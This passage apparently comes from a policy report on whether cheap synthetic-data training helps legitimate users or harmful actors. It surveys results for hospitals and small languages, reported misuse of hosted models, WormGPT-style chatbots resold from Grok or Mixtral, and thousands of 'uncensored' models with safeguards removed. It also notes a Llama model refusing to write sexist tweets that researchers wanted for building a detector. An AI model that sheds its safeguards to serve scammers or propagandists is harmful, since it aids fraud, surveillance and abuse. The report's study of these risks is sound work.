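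Machine-learning expertise is also less of an obstacle than in 2023. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that goes well beyond Prompt2Model's fixed procedure. It too starts from a plain-language description of the task. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searches the web for data, has a teacher model write examples where it finds none, sets some aside for testing, and trains at least two versions of the student model at a time. It then studies the errors, changes the data or the settings, and tries again. If a change makes the student worse, the agent goes back to the previous version. Each round of training takes 2 to 30 minutes, and classification tasks typically need 100 to 200 examples.

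On eight benchmarks, the agent improved small models by 1.6 to 83.8 points. These gains are weaker evidence about synthetic data than they seem, because the agent downloads the real data when the task is a known benchmark. Some of the improvement again came from learning the answer format. On a multiple-choice science test, one student model began at 5.3 per cent, far worse than guessing, and rose to 61.3 per cent once it had learned the format. Several more rounds, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, raised its score to 72.6 per cent. Even so, the agent made decisions that would once have needed an engineer.

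Other groups have automated the same work. In *One Request, Multiple Experts* (2025), a paper on electricity distribution networks, specialists wrote the instructions for the teacher and inspected samples of its output, and software did everything else. In one experiment in *DataFlow-Harness* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code wrote an entire data-generation pipeline from a description of the task, without any starting examples. The person in charge no longer needs to know how to train a model, though they still need to know the subject.

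Running costs have fallen as well, because a small student model can now do jobs that used to need a large one, even agent tasks that take many steps. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to use software tools by giving them synthetic tasks in simulated environments. These models matched or beat 32-billion-parameter models, and the largest also performed about as well as a 235-billion-parameter model on many of the tests.

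### Barriers that remain

All of these methods need a teacher model that can do the task and won't refuse it. The three Carnegie Mellon systems relied on commercial teachers, but open-weight models have since made this requirement easier to meet. Banerjee and colleagues generated their conversations with a teacher that had only 8 billion parameters. The agent that Atreja and colleagues describe uses the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to write worked reasoning in mathematics and science, although it depends on commercial models for other tasks.

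The teacher model's limited ability is harder to overcome, because a teacher cannot reliably write correct examples of something it does badly. Davidson and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher and a student of 4 billion parameters. On school mathematics, where the teacher was right 88 per cent of the time, the student reached about 75 per cent and was still improving at the largest data size. Harder examples helped it more than easy ones. On questions from Swiss, EU and international law exams, the teacher was right only 57 per cent of the time, and an automatic check rejected 61 per cent of the examples it wrote. Among the remaining examples, only the easier ones improved the student as more were added. In subjects like this, generating more data cannot replace a better teacher or people who know the subject.

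Automation has helped least with checking quality. Gandhi and colleagues read 300 of DataTune's examples for the code-description task and found that 12 per cent had the wrong label. Plain generation was slightly worse, at 13.4 per cent. A user could test the finished model on generated questions instead of real ones, but this does not always work. Viswanathan and colleagues ranked ten models by their scores on generated tests and on real ones. The two rankings agreed fairly well for two tasks, but for the time-expression task the agreement was too weak to distinguish from chance.

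Automatic checks catch only the errors that somebody thought to check for, as Greco and colleagues acknowledge. They can also remove rare or difficult examples along with bad ones, and leave the dataset less varied than its designer intended. A model that CrowdStrike fine-tuned with the toolkit produced valid database queries 96 per cent of the time, but scored only 2.5 out of 5 on whether the queries matched what the user had asked for. A query that returns the wrong records can be worse than one that fails, because the user may not notice the error. To find such errors, a developer needs real examples and someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Testing the passenger-distress model still took thousands of human judgements.

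Languages that models handle less well also remain a problem, though a smaller one than in 2023. Using a better student model fixed most of the failure on Japanese. But Japanese and Russian are easy tests, because together they have hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online. Pecher and colleagues found that synthetic data fell behind human data mainly in less widely used languages. SYNTH was meant to be multilingual, yet only about a fifth of it is in languages other than English. Its source articles reflect what English-speaking Wikipedia editors consider important, and its reasoning is in English even when the question is not.

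Finally, a trained model still has to be put to use. Prompt2Model can make a web page for trying out a model, but a company that wants to sort its messages has to connect the model to its mail system, decide what happens to each category, and notice when customers start writing about something new. The system that Atreja and colleagues built mainly helps with upkeep. Its agent studies the recorded mistakes of a model already in use and retrains it to correct them. In one trial, the agent used a log of about 3,000 requests, each marked with whether the model had answered correctly, to raise the accuracy of a model that recognises what customers want. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 99.3 per cent. Simply retraining on whatever came in made some models worse, by as much as 43 points. Keeping a model working in this way takes users, records and time, which someone who has only a training method would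 still need to find.

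## Who gains from wider access, and how much?

Premise 4, that easier methods help legitimate users, is simpler to test than the premises about harmful actors, because many legitimate users publish their results. Researchers have tried synthetic training data on smaller languages, patient records, political texts and online abuse. Many of these studies compare a student model trained on synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of human-labelled data, and the one trained on human-labelled data usually performs better. But people who turn to synthetic data often have no human-labelled data. They need to compare it with their next best option, which today is usually to give the task directly to a general model.

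### Languages with little labelled text

Speakers of smaller languages ought to gain a lot, because few companies will pay people to label text in Welsh or Telugu. Pecher and colleagues found that these languages did gain more than others, at least relative to the teacher model, Llama 3 70B. In the five with the fewest resources (Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh), fine-tuned students beat the teacher by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 5 to 6 points in English and German. Llama 3 70B dates from 2024, though, and newer models may classify these languages better. Training was also unreliable. Some students did worse than random guessing, and a beginner might not know that different training settings could fix this.

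Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, compared synthetic with real data in the same 11 languages, using 100 examples per label. They measured F1, a score that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. When the task was to identify what a virtual assistant's user wants, student models scored 93 out of 100 with the best synthetic English data and 95 with real data. In Welsh, the scores were 77 and 91. When the task was to sort sentences by topic, however, synthetic data scored about 11 points lower than real data in both languages, so the language was not the only obstacle. Showing the teacher models ten real Welsh examples per label instead of ten English ones raised the Welsh score on the virtual-assistant task from 69 to 74.

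Viswanathan and colleagues feared that a teacher model trained mostly on English could widen the gap between languages. On the virtual-assistant task, the gap was wider with synthetic data than with real data, with Welsh trailing English by 16 points instead of 4. But a developer with no real data would otherwise have to ask the large model to classify the text. Compared with that approach, Pecher and colleagues' student models improved more in the smaller languages than in English.

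The smallest languages may gain least. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) tested teacher models in six languages and found that they worked better in languages with more text in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It warns that languages with little text online may fall further behind, and that student models can pick up a teacher's cultural biases and weaknesses. *TopXGen* (2025), which generates training data for translation models, needs a teacher that already understands the language "pretty well". Web text can partly make up for a weak teacher, but good text on a wide range of subjects is hard to find in some languages.

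Translation can supply text in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of about 4.8 trillion tokens, made by translating English web pages into 36 languages. For 19 of 24 languages compared, it is larger than the biggest similar collection of original text, and more than ten times larger for the smallest of these languages. The translations keep the names, places and cultural references of the English originals.

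Synthetic speech could also help speakers of Africa's more than 2,300 languages, most of which have no working speech recognition. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) estimates that real speech data in Hausa cost about $345 an hour, and that synthetic speech costs less than 1 per cent as much. It proposes using synthetic speech to complement real recordings.

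*Kakugo* (2026), which describes a cheap way to build small models for low-resource languages, notes that some communities do not want their language digitised or automated, and that some regard models built without their involvement as "extractive digital colonialism". It recommends working with the community wherever possible. A developer who doesn't may build a working model that does not benefit the speakers.

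### Hospitals and patient records

Hospitals hold plenty of text, but privacy rules often make it hard to send to an outside provider, and few hospitals have the hardware to run a very large model. Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale* that many successful uses of large models in hospitals have depended on a technology company covering part of the cost. This limits which hospitals can take part.

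Woo and colleagues used an open-weight "teacher" model with 70 billion parameters to write questions and answers about hospital discharge summaries. They then trained a "student" model with 8 billion parameters on those questions and answers. In one test, the models answered 23 questions, based on the entry criteria of a drug trial, about each of 100 patient notes. The student averaged 93 per cent and the teacher 89, with yes and no answers weighted equally. On 1,000 questions that the teacher had written and people had checked, the student scored 89 per cent and the teacher 76. But the teacher did better on a set of real patient records from a 2018 research competition. Woo and colleagues warn that good scores are much easier to get on synthetic questions than on tests written entirely by people.

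A model trained on real patient records may reveal parts of them, so a hospital that builds one cannot safely share it. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, tried to avoid this problem at a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. A psychiatrist and a psychologist had already marked symptoms and related concepts in 2,000 notes. The researchers gave a teacher model only short phrases that the clinicians had marked, and had it write new Spanish sentences containing them. Training a student model on these sentences took about four hours on a single graphics card. The student scored 79 out of 100 on real notes, compared with 86 for the same model trained on real notes.

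The student relied heavily on earlier human work. Clinicians supplied the phrases, and an older rule-based program labelled further symptoms in the synthetic sentences. Without those extra labels, the student scored 49, below the 60 that the same model scored with no training. A hospital starting without the phrases or the program could not have repeated this cheaply. Other Spanish-speaking hospitals may gain the most, because the researchers can share the finished model without exposing anyone's records.

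A hospital with no real notes to test on could easily overestimate how well a model trained on synthetic notes works. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained small models to find names, dates, addresses and contact details in patient notes so that hospitals could remove them before sharing the notes. After training on 20,000 synthetic notes, the models scored 99.7 out of 100 at finding addresses in other synthetic notes, but only 2.7 on real hospital notes. They did better on dates, which follow regular patterns, scoring 43 on real notes. The scoring was strict, since a model had to mark exactly the right words. Even so, a hospital that trusted the first figure might have released many of its patients' addresses. Training on a mix of synthetic notes and real legal documents worked better than training on either alone.

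Synthetic text does not protect privacy by itself. In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) built software that measures, among other things, how often personal details from real records reappear in synthetic ones. They tested it on European court cases and clinical notes. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the output, gave the best protection but made the text less useful for training.

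### Small research groups, firms and public bodies

Small research groups often need to sort more text than they can afford to label. In *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024) trained a classifier to sort sentences from British party manifestos into seven political topics. They kept the training set at 3,500 sentences and replaced a growing share with synthetic ones. The classifier scored 64 out of 100 with only human-labelled sentences, 60 when 70 per cent were synthetic, and 52 when all were. A group that could afford only about 1,000 labels would therefore have lost only four points by using synthetic sentences for the rest. It would still have needed to know the subject, because the model that generated the synthetic sentences wrote better ones when its instructions drew on political scientists' detailed definitions.

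Among public bodies, the clearest case is the passenger-distress model of RATP, the Paris transport operator. But RATP is a large organisation and had expert partners.

There is less evidence about who uses synthetic data in everyday work. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. The builders described synthetic data as crucial where real data were scarce, and as a competitive edge. Most worked on products or research, in jobs such as applied scientist or software engineer. The study recruited only people already developing generative AI, so it could not have found a charity or small clinic that had started using these tools.

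Even these professionals mostly checked their synthetic data by "eyeballing" a sample, and someone with less experience is unlikely to check more carefully. The professionals also had trouble getting models to portray underrepresented groups accurately, and the specialists worried about stereotypes.

Academic researchers, whom Taori and colleagues hoped to help, clearly use synthetic data, since they carried out most of the studies in this section. These studies show that a skilled team can build something useful for a hospital or a small language community. The teams tested their models on stored records and benchmark data, so the studies do not show that the hospital or the community could have built the models alone. Viswanathan and colleagues built their tool for people without the expertise to design a model, but there is still very little evidence about this group.

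### People who build abuse detectors

Developers of software that detects online abuse need examples of it, which are unpleasant to collect and hard to share. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes several successes with synthetic examples. One group generated a million examples and improved detection of hate speech on several datasets, mainly because the detectors missed less of it. Another used 274,000 synthetic entries to cover veiled abuse of more demographic groups than people could have covered by hand. A third used tweets rephrased in African American English to check how a detector treated that dialect.

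Synthetic examples can also reduce the number of people who have to look at disturbing material, because only a few authorised specialists need to handle the originals. Synthetic data can fill gaps where a dataset has too few examples of abuse against a minority, although the model that generates them may be biased. Johansson and colleagues recommend sharing such data only with trusted parties who need it, because others could use it to produce more abuse.

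In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four existing abuse detectors, including ones from OpenAI and Google, on synthetic comments generated in the voices of many different invented users. They suspected that public test sets overstate how well detectors work, because the sets lack variety and the detectors may have seen them during training. The detectors caught an average of 31 per cent of the abusive synthetic comments, compared with 63 per cent on an older test set with the same categories of abuse and between 69 and 94 per cent on five others. On trolling, they caught 13.5 per cent, compared with 24 and 29 per cent on two earlier sets.

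A low detection rate would mean little if the comments were harmless, so five people judged a sample of 100, half of them meant to be harmful. Their majority verdict matched the intention in 96 per cent of cases. The test was fairly easy because the models had written the other half to be helpful. The results still give the detectors' makers a good idea of what their tools miss. Lee and colleagues put their dataset online for anyone to use, contrary to what Johansson and colleagues had recommended.

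Lee and colleagues did not train detectors on their comments, so their results do not show that doing so would close the gap. Training on synthetic data has had mixed results elsewhere. Birkenmaier and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sexist tweets, and adding synthetic examples raised its score from 89 to at most 90. With 90 per cent synthetic data, the score fell to 81. Defenders may also struggle to get the data. The standard Llama model refused to write sexist tweets for this study, even though the researchers wanted them for detecting sexism.

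### When a general model would do as well

Several of these studies also gave the same task directly to a general model. The table shows scores out of 100. The studies used different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Student trained on synthetic data only | General model, given the task directly | Model trained on human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms in Spanish notes (Frydman-Gani and colleagues) | 79 | 74 | 86 |
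| Drug-trial questions about patients (Woo and colleagues) | 93 | 89 | – |
| Topics in party manifestos (Birkenmaier and colleagues) | 52 | 43 | 64 |
| Sexist tweets (Birkenmaier and colleagues) | 64 | 91 | 89 |
| Passengers in distress (*Model in Distress*) | 79.5 | 78.5 | – |

The student model leads on four of the five tasks, by 1 to 9 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat even the classifier trained on human labels at identifying sexist tweets. Large models may already handle familiar tasks like this one well, as Pecher and colleagues found with sentiment classification. Their student models did far better on less common tasks, beating the teacher by up to 40 points in the smaller languages on the virtual-assistant task.

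The general models in the first four rows date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but student models with newer teachers might too, so it is hard to say how they would compare now. The closest result, on passenger distress, came from the study with the most recent models.

For many users, then, accuracy is a weak reason to build a student. A charity that wants to sort 5,000 messages, and is free to share them, would probably do better to pay a provider for brief use of a large model. The case for a student is stronger for a hospital with millions of confidential notes, or for anyone who has to keep running costs very low. But even a hospital may not need to train anything. The 74 in the first row came from an open-weight model that the researchers ran in their own secure environment, with up to five examples of each symptom in its instructions. Training the same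 model on synthetic data added five points, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the gain from having a model at all.

### Provider terms and paid annotators

Some practitioners who want to train a student model may find that the teacher's provider forbids it. OpenAI's terms still restrict the use of its models' outputs to build competing ones, and so do Anthropic's, according to a Reuters report from November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. Woo and colleagues thought that OpenAI's terms would probably rule out even a model for reading patient notes if it had learned from GPT-4. A narrower reading seems possible, since a hospital is unlikely to use such a model in place of ChatGPT, but its lawyers may not want to rely on that reading. Woo, Pecher and Frydman-Gani and their respective colleagues all avoided the problem by using Meta's open-weight Llama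 models as teachers. The restriction mainly limits careful users' choice of teacher, because people who intend harm can ignore it.

Paid annotators may lose work, since much of the money users save would otherwise go to wages. Ge and colleagues raised this concern about their own method. Kapania and colleagues found in interviews that developers increasingly use models for labelling and scoring that people used to do, but the interviews cannot show how much paid work has disappeared.

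Annotators lose income to synthetic data only if someone would otherwise have hired them. A volunteer with no budget who generates data for a small language takes nobody's job, but a company that could have paid for labels may well be replacing annotators. Annotators therefore lose the most income when the user is not under-resourced.

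## Have people who intend harm built language models this way?

Hospitals and universities publish what they build, but fraudsters and censors rarely do. The evidence about them comes mostly from security companies, academic studies of public websites, and AI companies that have closed their accounts. Much of it concerns people who used a language model, which is far easier than building one. A harmful actor might:

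- send requests to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers;
- run an open-weight model that someone else has trained;
- fine-tune a model on text that people wrote;
- have one model generate training data and train another on them.

Only the last of these would show harmful actors using synthetic training data. Fine-tuning on human text is still relevant to premise 2, that the cost of building a model was holding some harmful actors back, because it shows that somebody wanted a specialised model enough to make one.

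### Scams and propaganda on hosted models

AI companies mostly report misuse of their own hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a gang, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam on Indonesian men. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and scammers later pressed them for ever larger payments. The gang wrote some messages with ChatGPT and automated others through OpenAI's service for software developers. Its own records suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of men at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. The gang used hosted models and lost its accounts, although a small private model might have handled such repetitive conversations more cheaply, and OpenAI could not have cut it off.

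The same report covers Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. One of its operators asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven tweets, and six accounts on X each posted one. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the text. If so, a specialised model would have gained the smaller account few extra views.

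Later reports describe similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of the research that the organisation published.

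Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. According to CyberScoop (2026), the operations included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and work by a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to exploit software flaws. These people used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. Some of them were skilled, so lack of skill does not seem to be the only reason harmful actors use hosted models.

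### Private models for propaganda and surveillance

CopyCop, a covert Russian propaganda network, runs its own language models. The security company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, many of them posing as local news outlets. The company believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. The network uses language models to rewrite articles from real news outlets for the sites, often with a pro-Russian slant.

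Recorded Future has good evidence that the network hosts its own models. A website tied to Dougan displayed a login page for software for chatting with models on private servers. In an interview on French television, Dougan showed a script that called a program for running models locally. Some of the network's articles still contained model output addressed to the user, including a statement that the model's knowledge cutoff was January 2023.

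The evidence about which model the network uses is weaker. Dougan had mentioned an altered version of Meta's open-weight Llama. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model whose knowledge ended at about the right time, and named the two most popular altered versions of Llama 3 8B, neither of which has the original's safeguards. Recorded Future first says the network is likely using both, but later says the network is "potentially" using one. Other people had made both versions and put them online for anyone to download.

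It is unclear whether CopyCop has trained a model itself. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no existing model was very good at amplifying Russian news and said, "we need to train it from the Russian perspective". He also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles on which to fine-tune Western models. Recorded Future does not report whether TASS agreed or whether any training followed. If it did, the training data would have been TASS articles, so no teacher model would have been needed to generate the data.

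CopyCop had a reason to want a better model, because its operators struggled to get output in the format their websites needed. Recorded Future thinks the altered models probably follow instructions less reliably than the originals. Fine-tuning often corrects such faults. Money was probably not the main obstacle, because Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

A Chinese case comes closer to state surveillance. OpenAI's February report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. These reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and open-weight models run on local computers for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with the language models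 DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the operations, but could not confirm which models the teams had used.

Monitoring posts and profiling the people who write them are sorting tasks, which suit small specialised models. But "experimented" could mean anything from typing in a few requests to training a classifier on thousands of labelled posts. In June, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) described another group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had asked ChatGPT for help designing systems to monitor social media. The requests show that somebody wanted such a system, but not that they trained a model for it.

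### The products sold as WormGPT

Criminals can also buy access to a model. The original WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum in mid-2023 as a chatbot that would help with crime, and shut down that August after a journalist identified its maker. Other sellers have since used the name. Simonovich (2025) investigated two of these products for the security company Cato Networks in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, to find out whether criminals had begun to train their own models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a third, WormGPT 4, and a free rival called KawaiiGPT.

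| Product | Underlying model | Evidence for the model | Training on criminal material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 | Published reports | The maker's claim |
| "xzin0vich" WormGPT (2024) | Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral | The chatbot's hidden instructions and technical details it gave | Simonovich thinks it likely |
| "keanu" WormGPT (2025) | Grok, xAI's hosted model | The chatbot's own answers | None reported |
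| WormGPT 4 (2025) | Not disclosed | – | The developers neither confirm nor deny it |
| KawaiiGPT (2025) | Not disclosed | – | The maker claims a custom-built model |

Simonovich concluded that both products he tested were adapted from existing models, not built from scratch by criminals. This is an inference, because chatbots can be wrong about what they are, though he expressed high confidence that one was based on Mixtral. He also suggested that the seller of that product had probably fine-tuned it on illicit data, but this is much less certain because he never saw any such data.

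The maker of the original WormGPT claimed to have fine-tuned it. According to Unit 42, the data allegedly included malicious code, descriptions of how to exploit software flaws, and templates for phishing messages. If so, a criminal built a specialised language model, probably from material already in circulation. But the claim also helped to sell the product, which cost €60 to €100 a month. A seller could hardly charge that for a 2021 model that anyone could download for free. KawaiiGPT's maker had a similar reason to call it custom-built, but it may depend on other companies' models, since one of the maker's updates mentions Grok and Claude.

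The prices suggest that some criminals will pay for a chatbot that doesn't refuse their requests. This demand doesn't require a specialised model, and the "keanu" product met it by reselling Grok. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025) reports that the Cato researchers had seen "some evidence" that criminals were recruiting AI experts to create custom models, but it does not describe that evidence or any model that resulted.

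### Eleven thousand models without safeguards

The best evidence about training data comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of models and datasets on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues looked for "uncensored" models, which lack safeguards against producing harmful text. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They then built a program to classify each model from its description and its links to other models and datasets, and it classified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested 84 of these and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored.

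People trained or fine-tuned only 1,620 of the 11,598 models, about one in seven. Another 8,647 are compressed copies of other models, made to run on cheaper hardware, and 744 combine existing models. The datasets behind the models are named for only 637 of them.

Lin and colleagues also classed 398 datasets as "toxic" because they contain harmful text. Language models generated 55 of these, and at least 11 of the 55 came from uncensored models. One was a collection of racist text. Another 28 datasets came from websites such as Reddit and role-play forums, and 28 more from combining or cutting down older toxic datasets. The study collected datasets that people had used to train or fine-tune models, so the 55 are direct evidence that people have trained language models on harmful synthetic text.

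However, the study does not show who these people were or what they wanted. It labelled datasets by content, not purpose, so some of these people may have been building abuse detectors. It also does not report how many models were trained on the 55 datasets, or whether anyone used those models to hurt somebody.

The count of models is an even poorer guide to intent. The most popular model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an early version of Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model. Developers state sexual role-play as a purpose for 3,446 models and offensive cybersecurity for 413, and some of the cybersecurity models come from companies that sell security tools. The study treats all sexual role-play as cybercrime. Some of it involves the sexual abuse of children, but much of the rest may be lawful adult fiction.

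Lin and colleagues also found 52 web applications that use these models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Two of the companies behind them had developed their own models, one for hacking and the other for sexual role-play and stories. Of 229 open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, most had benign purposes, but the researchers classed 14 as malicious, including one that imitates Adolf Hitler. Its maker fine-tuned a model of 410 million parameters, smaller than the passenger-distress detector, on Hitler's own speeches, books and letters. The model answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts. This is a clear case of someone building a small specialised model that produces hate speech, though the maker's aim is unknown.

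Lin and colleagues found 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty of the posts advertised applications that used such models. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up existing models as a substitute for products like WormGPT. The criminals in these posts were mostly sharing and selling access to models that other people had made.

### The dispute over distillation by Chinese companies

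The largest reported case of companies training on another model's output (distillation) is the subject of a dispute between the United States and China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Anthropic's threat report, published two days later, treats distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside fraud and weapons development.

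According to a news story on the website of the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. It says they aimed to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' live conversations to Claude, some containing sensitive information, and used its replies as training data. These are one company's allegations against its competitors, although the American agencies made a similar accusation.

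According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is a standard technique, but Anthropic objects to companies using it without permission, to build rival products, and through false accounts. Breaking a provider's terms does not by itself make someone a harmful actor, since a well-meaning hospital could do it too.

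A company that builds a competing chatbot may take business from Anthropic without intending to injure or oppress anyone. If it opened accounts under false names, it deceived Anthropic to get training data, but it did not build the model to deceive people. Other people could later use the model to cause harm. The Chinese police teams in OpenAI's February report said they had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the two families that Anthropic says benefited from Claude's output. However, the versions the teams named predate the exchanges that Anthropic reported in 2026.

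Even if all the allegations are true, they are weak evidence about whether publishing easier methods helps harmful actors. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot employ some of the world's leading AI developers, so they do not need a tool for people who lack expertise.

### Deepfake image models

Newer research on deepfakes supports the worry Viswanathan, Gandhi and their colleagues raised about unskilled malicious users. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable image models that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96 per cent targeted women. Some depicted celebrities, and others depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many had labels or descriptions suggesting they were meant for making sexual images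 without the person's consent.

Making such a model can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The number of new ones grew faster after August 2024, when a better open-weight image model, Flux, came out. This is strong evidence that when training a specialised model becomes cheap and simple, many people will train models that harm others. The true number may be higher, since the researchers counted only models on public websites. They judged each model's purpose from its labels and description, and did not use any to make images. Their institute reported in an update to the study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, that the main host, Civitai, had promised to remove all the models studied.

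The comparison with language models has two important limits. The image models were trained on pictures of real people, which are easy to copy from social media, so their makers had no need for synthetic data. The makers also had a stronger reason to train a model, because a general image model cannot produce convincing pictures of a private individual unless someone supplies that person's likeness. A general language model can already write a phishing message. It may lack a scammer's preferred style or a censor's list of forbidden topics, but the user can often put these in the instructions.

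### What silence in the record can show

Failing to find something is informative only if a search would probably have found it if it existed. Investigators have a good chance of learning how products on criminal forums work, because the sellers advertise and anyone can buy access. Simonovich tested two such products and found that both ran on existing models. These tests and the forum posts that Lin and colleagues collected are limited evidence that sellers of criminal chatbots mostly reused other people's models up to 2025.

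Investigators are much less likely to notice a model that its owner keeps private. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. AI companies would therefore report mostly misuse through prompting, even if many harmful actors were training their own models.

The two best-known cases of private use became known partly because the users were careless. CopyCop published articles with its model's remarks still in them, and the Chinese user described local models in reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit. A network that had fine-tuned a model to produce articles without such remarks would have left fewer clues. Even when investigators can tell that someone runs a private model, they may not be able to tell from its text whether that person trained it, or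 on what data.

The record may also be outdated, because most of the detailed evidence about private models and criminal products is from 2025, before Atreja and colleagues described their model-building agent.

The lack of reported cases is least informative for censorship and surveillance, where a small classifier may be most useful. Outsiders can study the text a chatbot produces, but a classifier may only hide a post or add a name to a list. The person affected cannot tell whether an official or a model made the decision, let alone whether the model was trained on synthetic data.

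## Does an easier method add risk, and do the benefits outweigh it?

Records of past misuse are too incomplete to show whether a new synthetic-data method has helped anyone do harm. Premise 3 is that the method gives harmful actors something they could not have got otherwise. Another way to test it is to compare what these actors could do with and without the method. The difference in harm is the marginal risk, which depends heavily on what alternative they are assumed to have. A method may seem to add a lot compared with paying annotators, but almost nothing compared with a similar method released a month earlier.

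### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The steps are adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of describing who might attack a system, how, and what stands in their way. They were designed for open-weight models but also work for training methods. This section applies them to two possible misuses: writing scam messages, and building a classifier that picks out a government's critics from social media posts.

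1. **Identify the threat.** This means naming the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. The scammers might be a small gang that wants persuasive messages in its victims' language. The classifier's owner would more likely be a security agency with staff, money and access to millions of posts.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Scammers already write messages by hand or with a chatbot. Agencies already search for keywords and pay people to read posts.
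3. **List the existing defences.** Spam filters, banks' checks and police work all apply to scams, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Critics of a government have less protection. They can use false names, coded language or encrypted messages.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The method probably adds little for the scammers, because general models already write fluent messages. It might add more for the agency, which could have a model read every post instead of having people read a sample.
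5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Email providers could use the same method to generate scam messages and train their filters on them. A critic can do nothing comparable against a classifier that the agency keeps to itself.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The judgement about scams assumes that the gang can find a model that won't refuse. The judgement about surveillance assumes that the agency was short of labelled posts. A state that has employed censors for years may have plenty, because every post they removed is a labelled example.

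The two misuses therefore get different answers, and neither is certain. Kapoor and colleagues also reached different conclusions about the two cases they examined. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could easily use the adapted models, and defences were weak.

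Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show an increase in risk on their own. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models.

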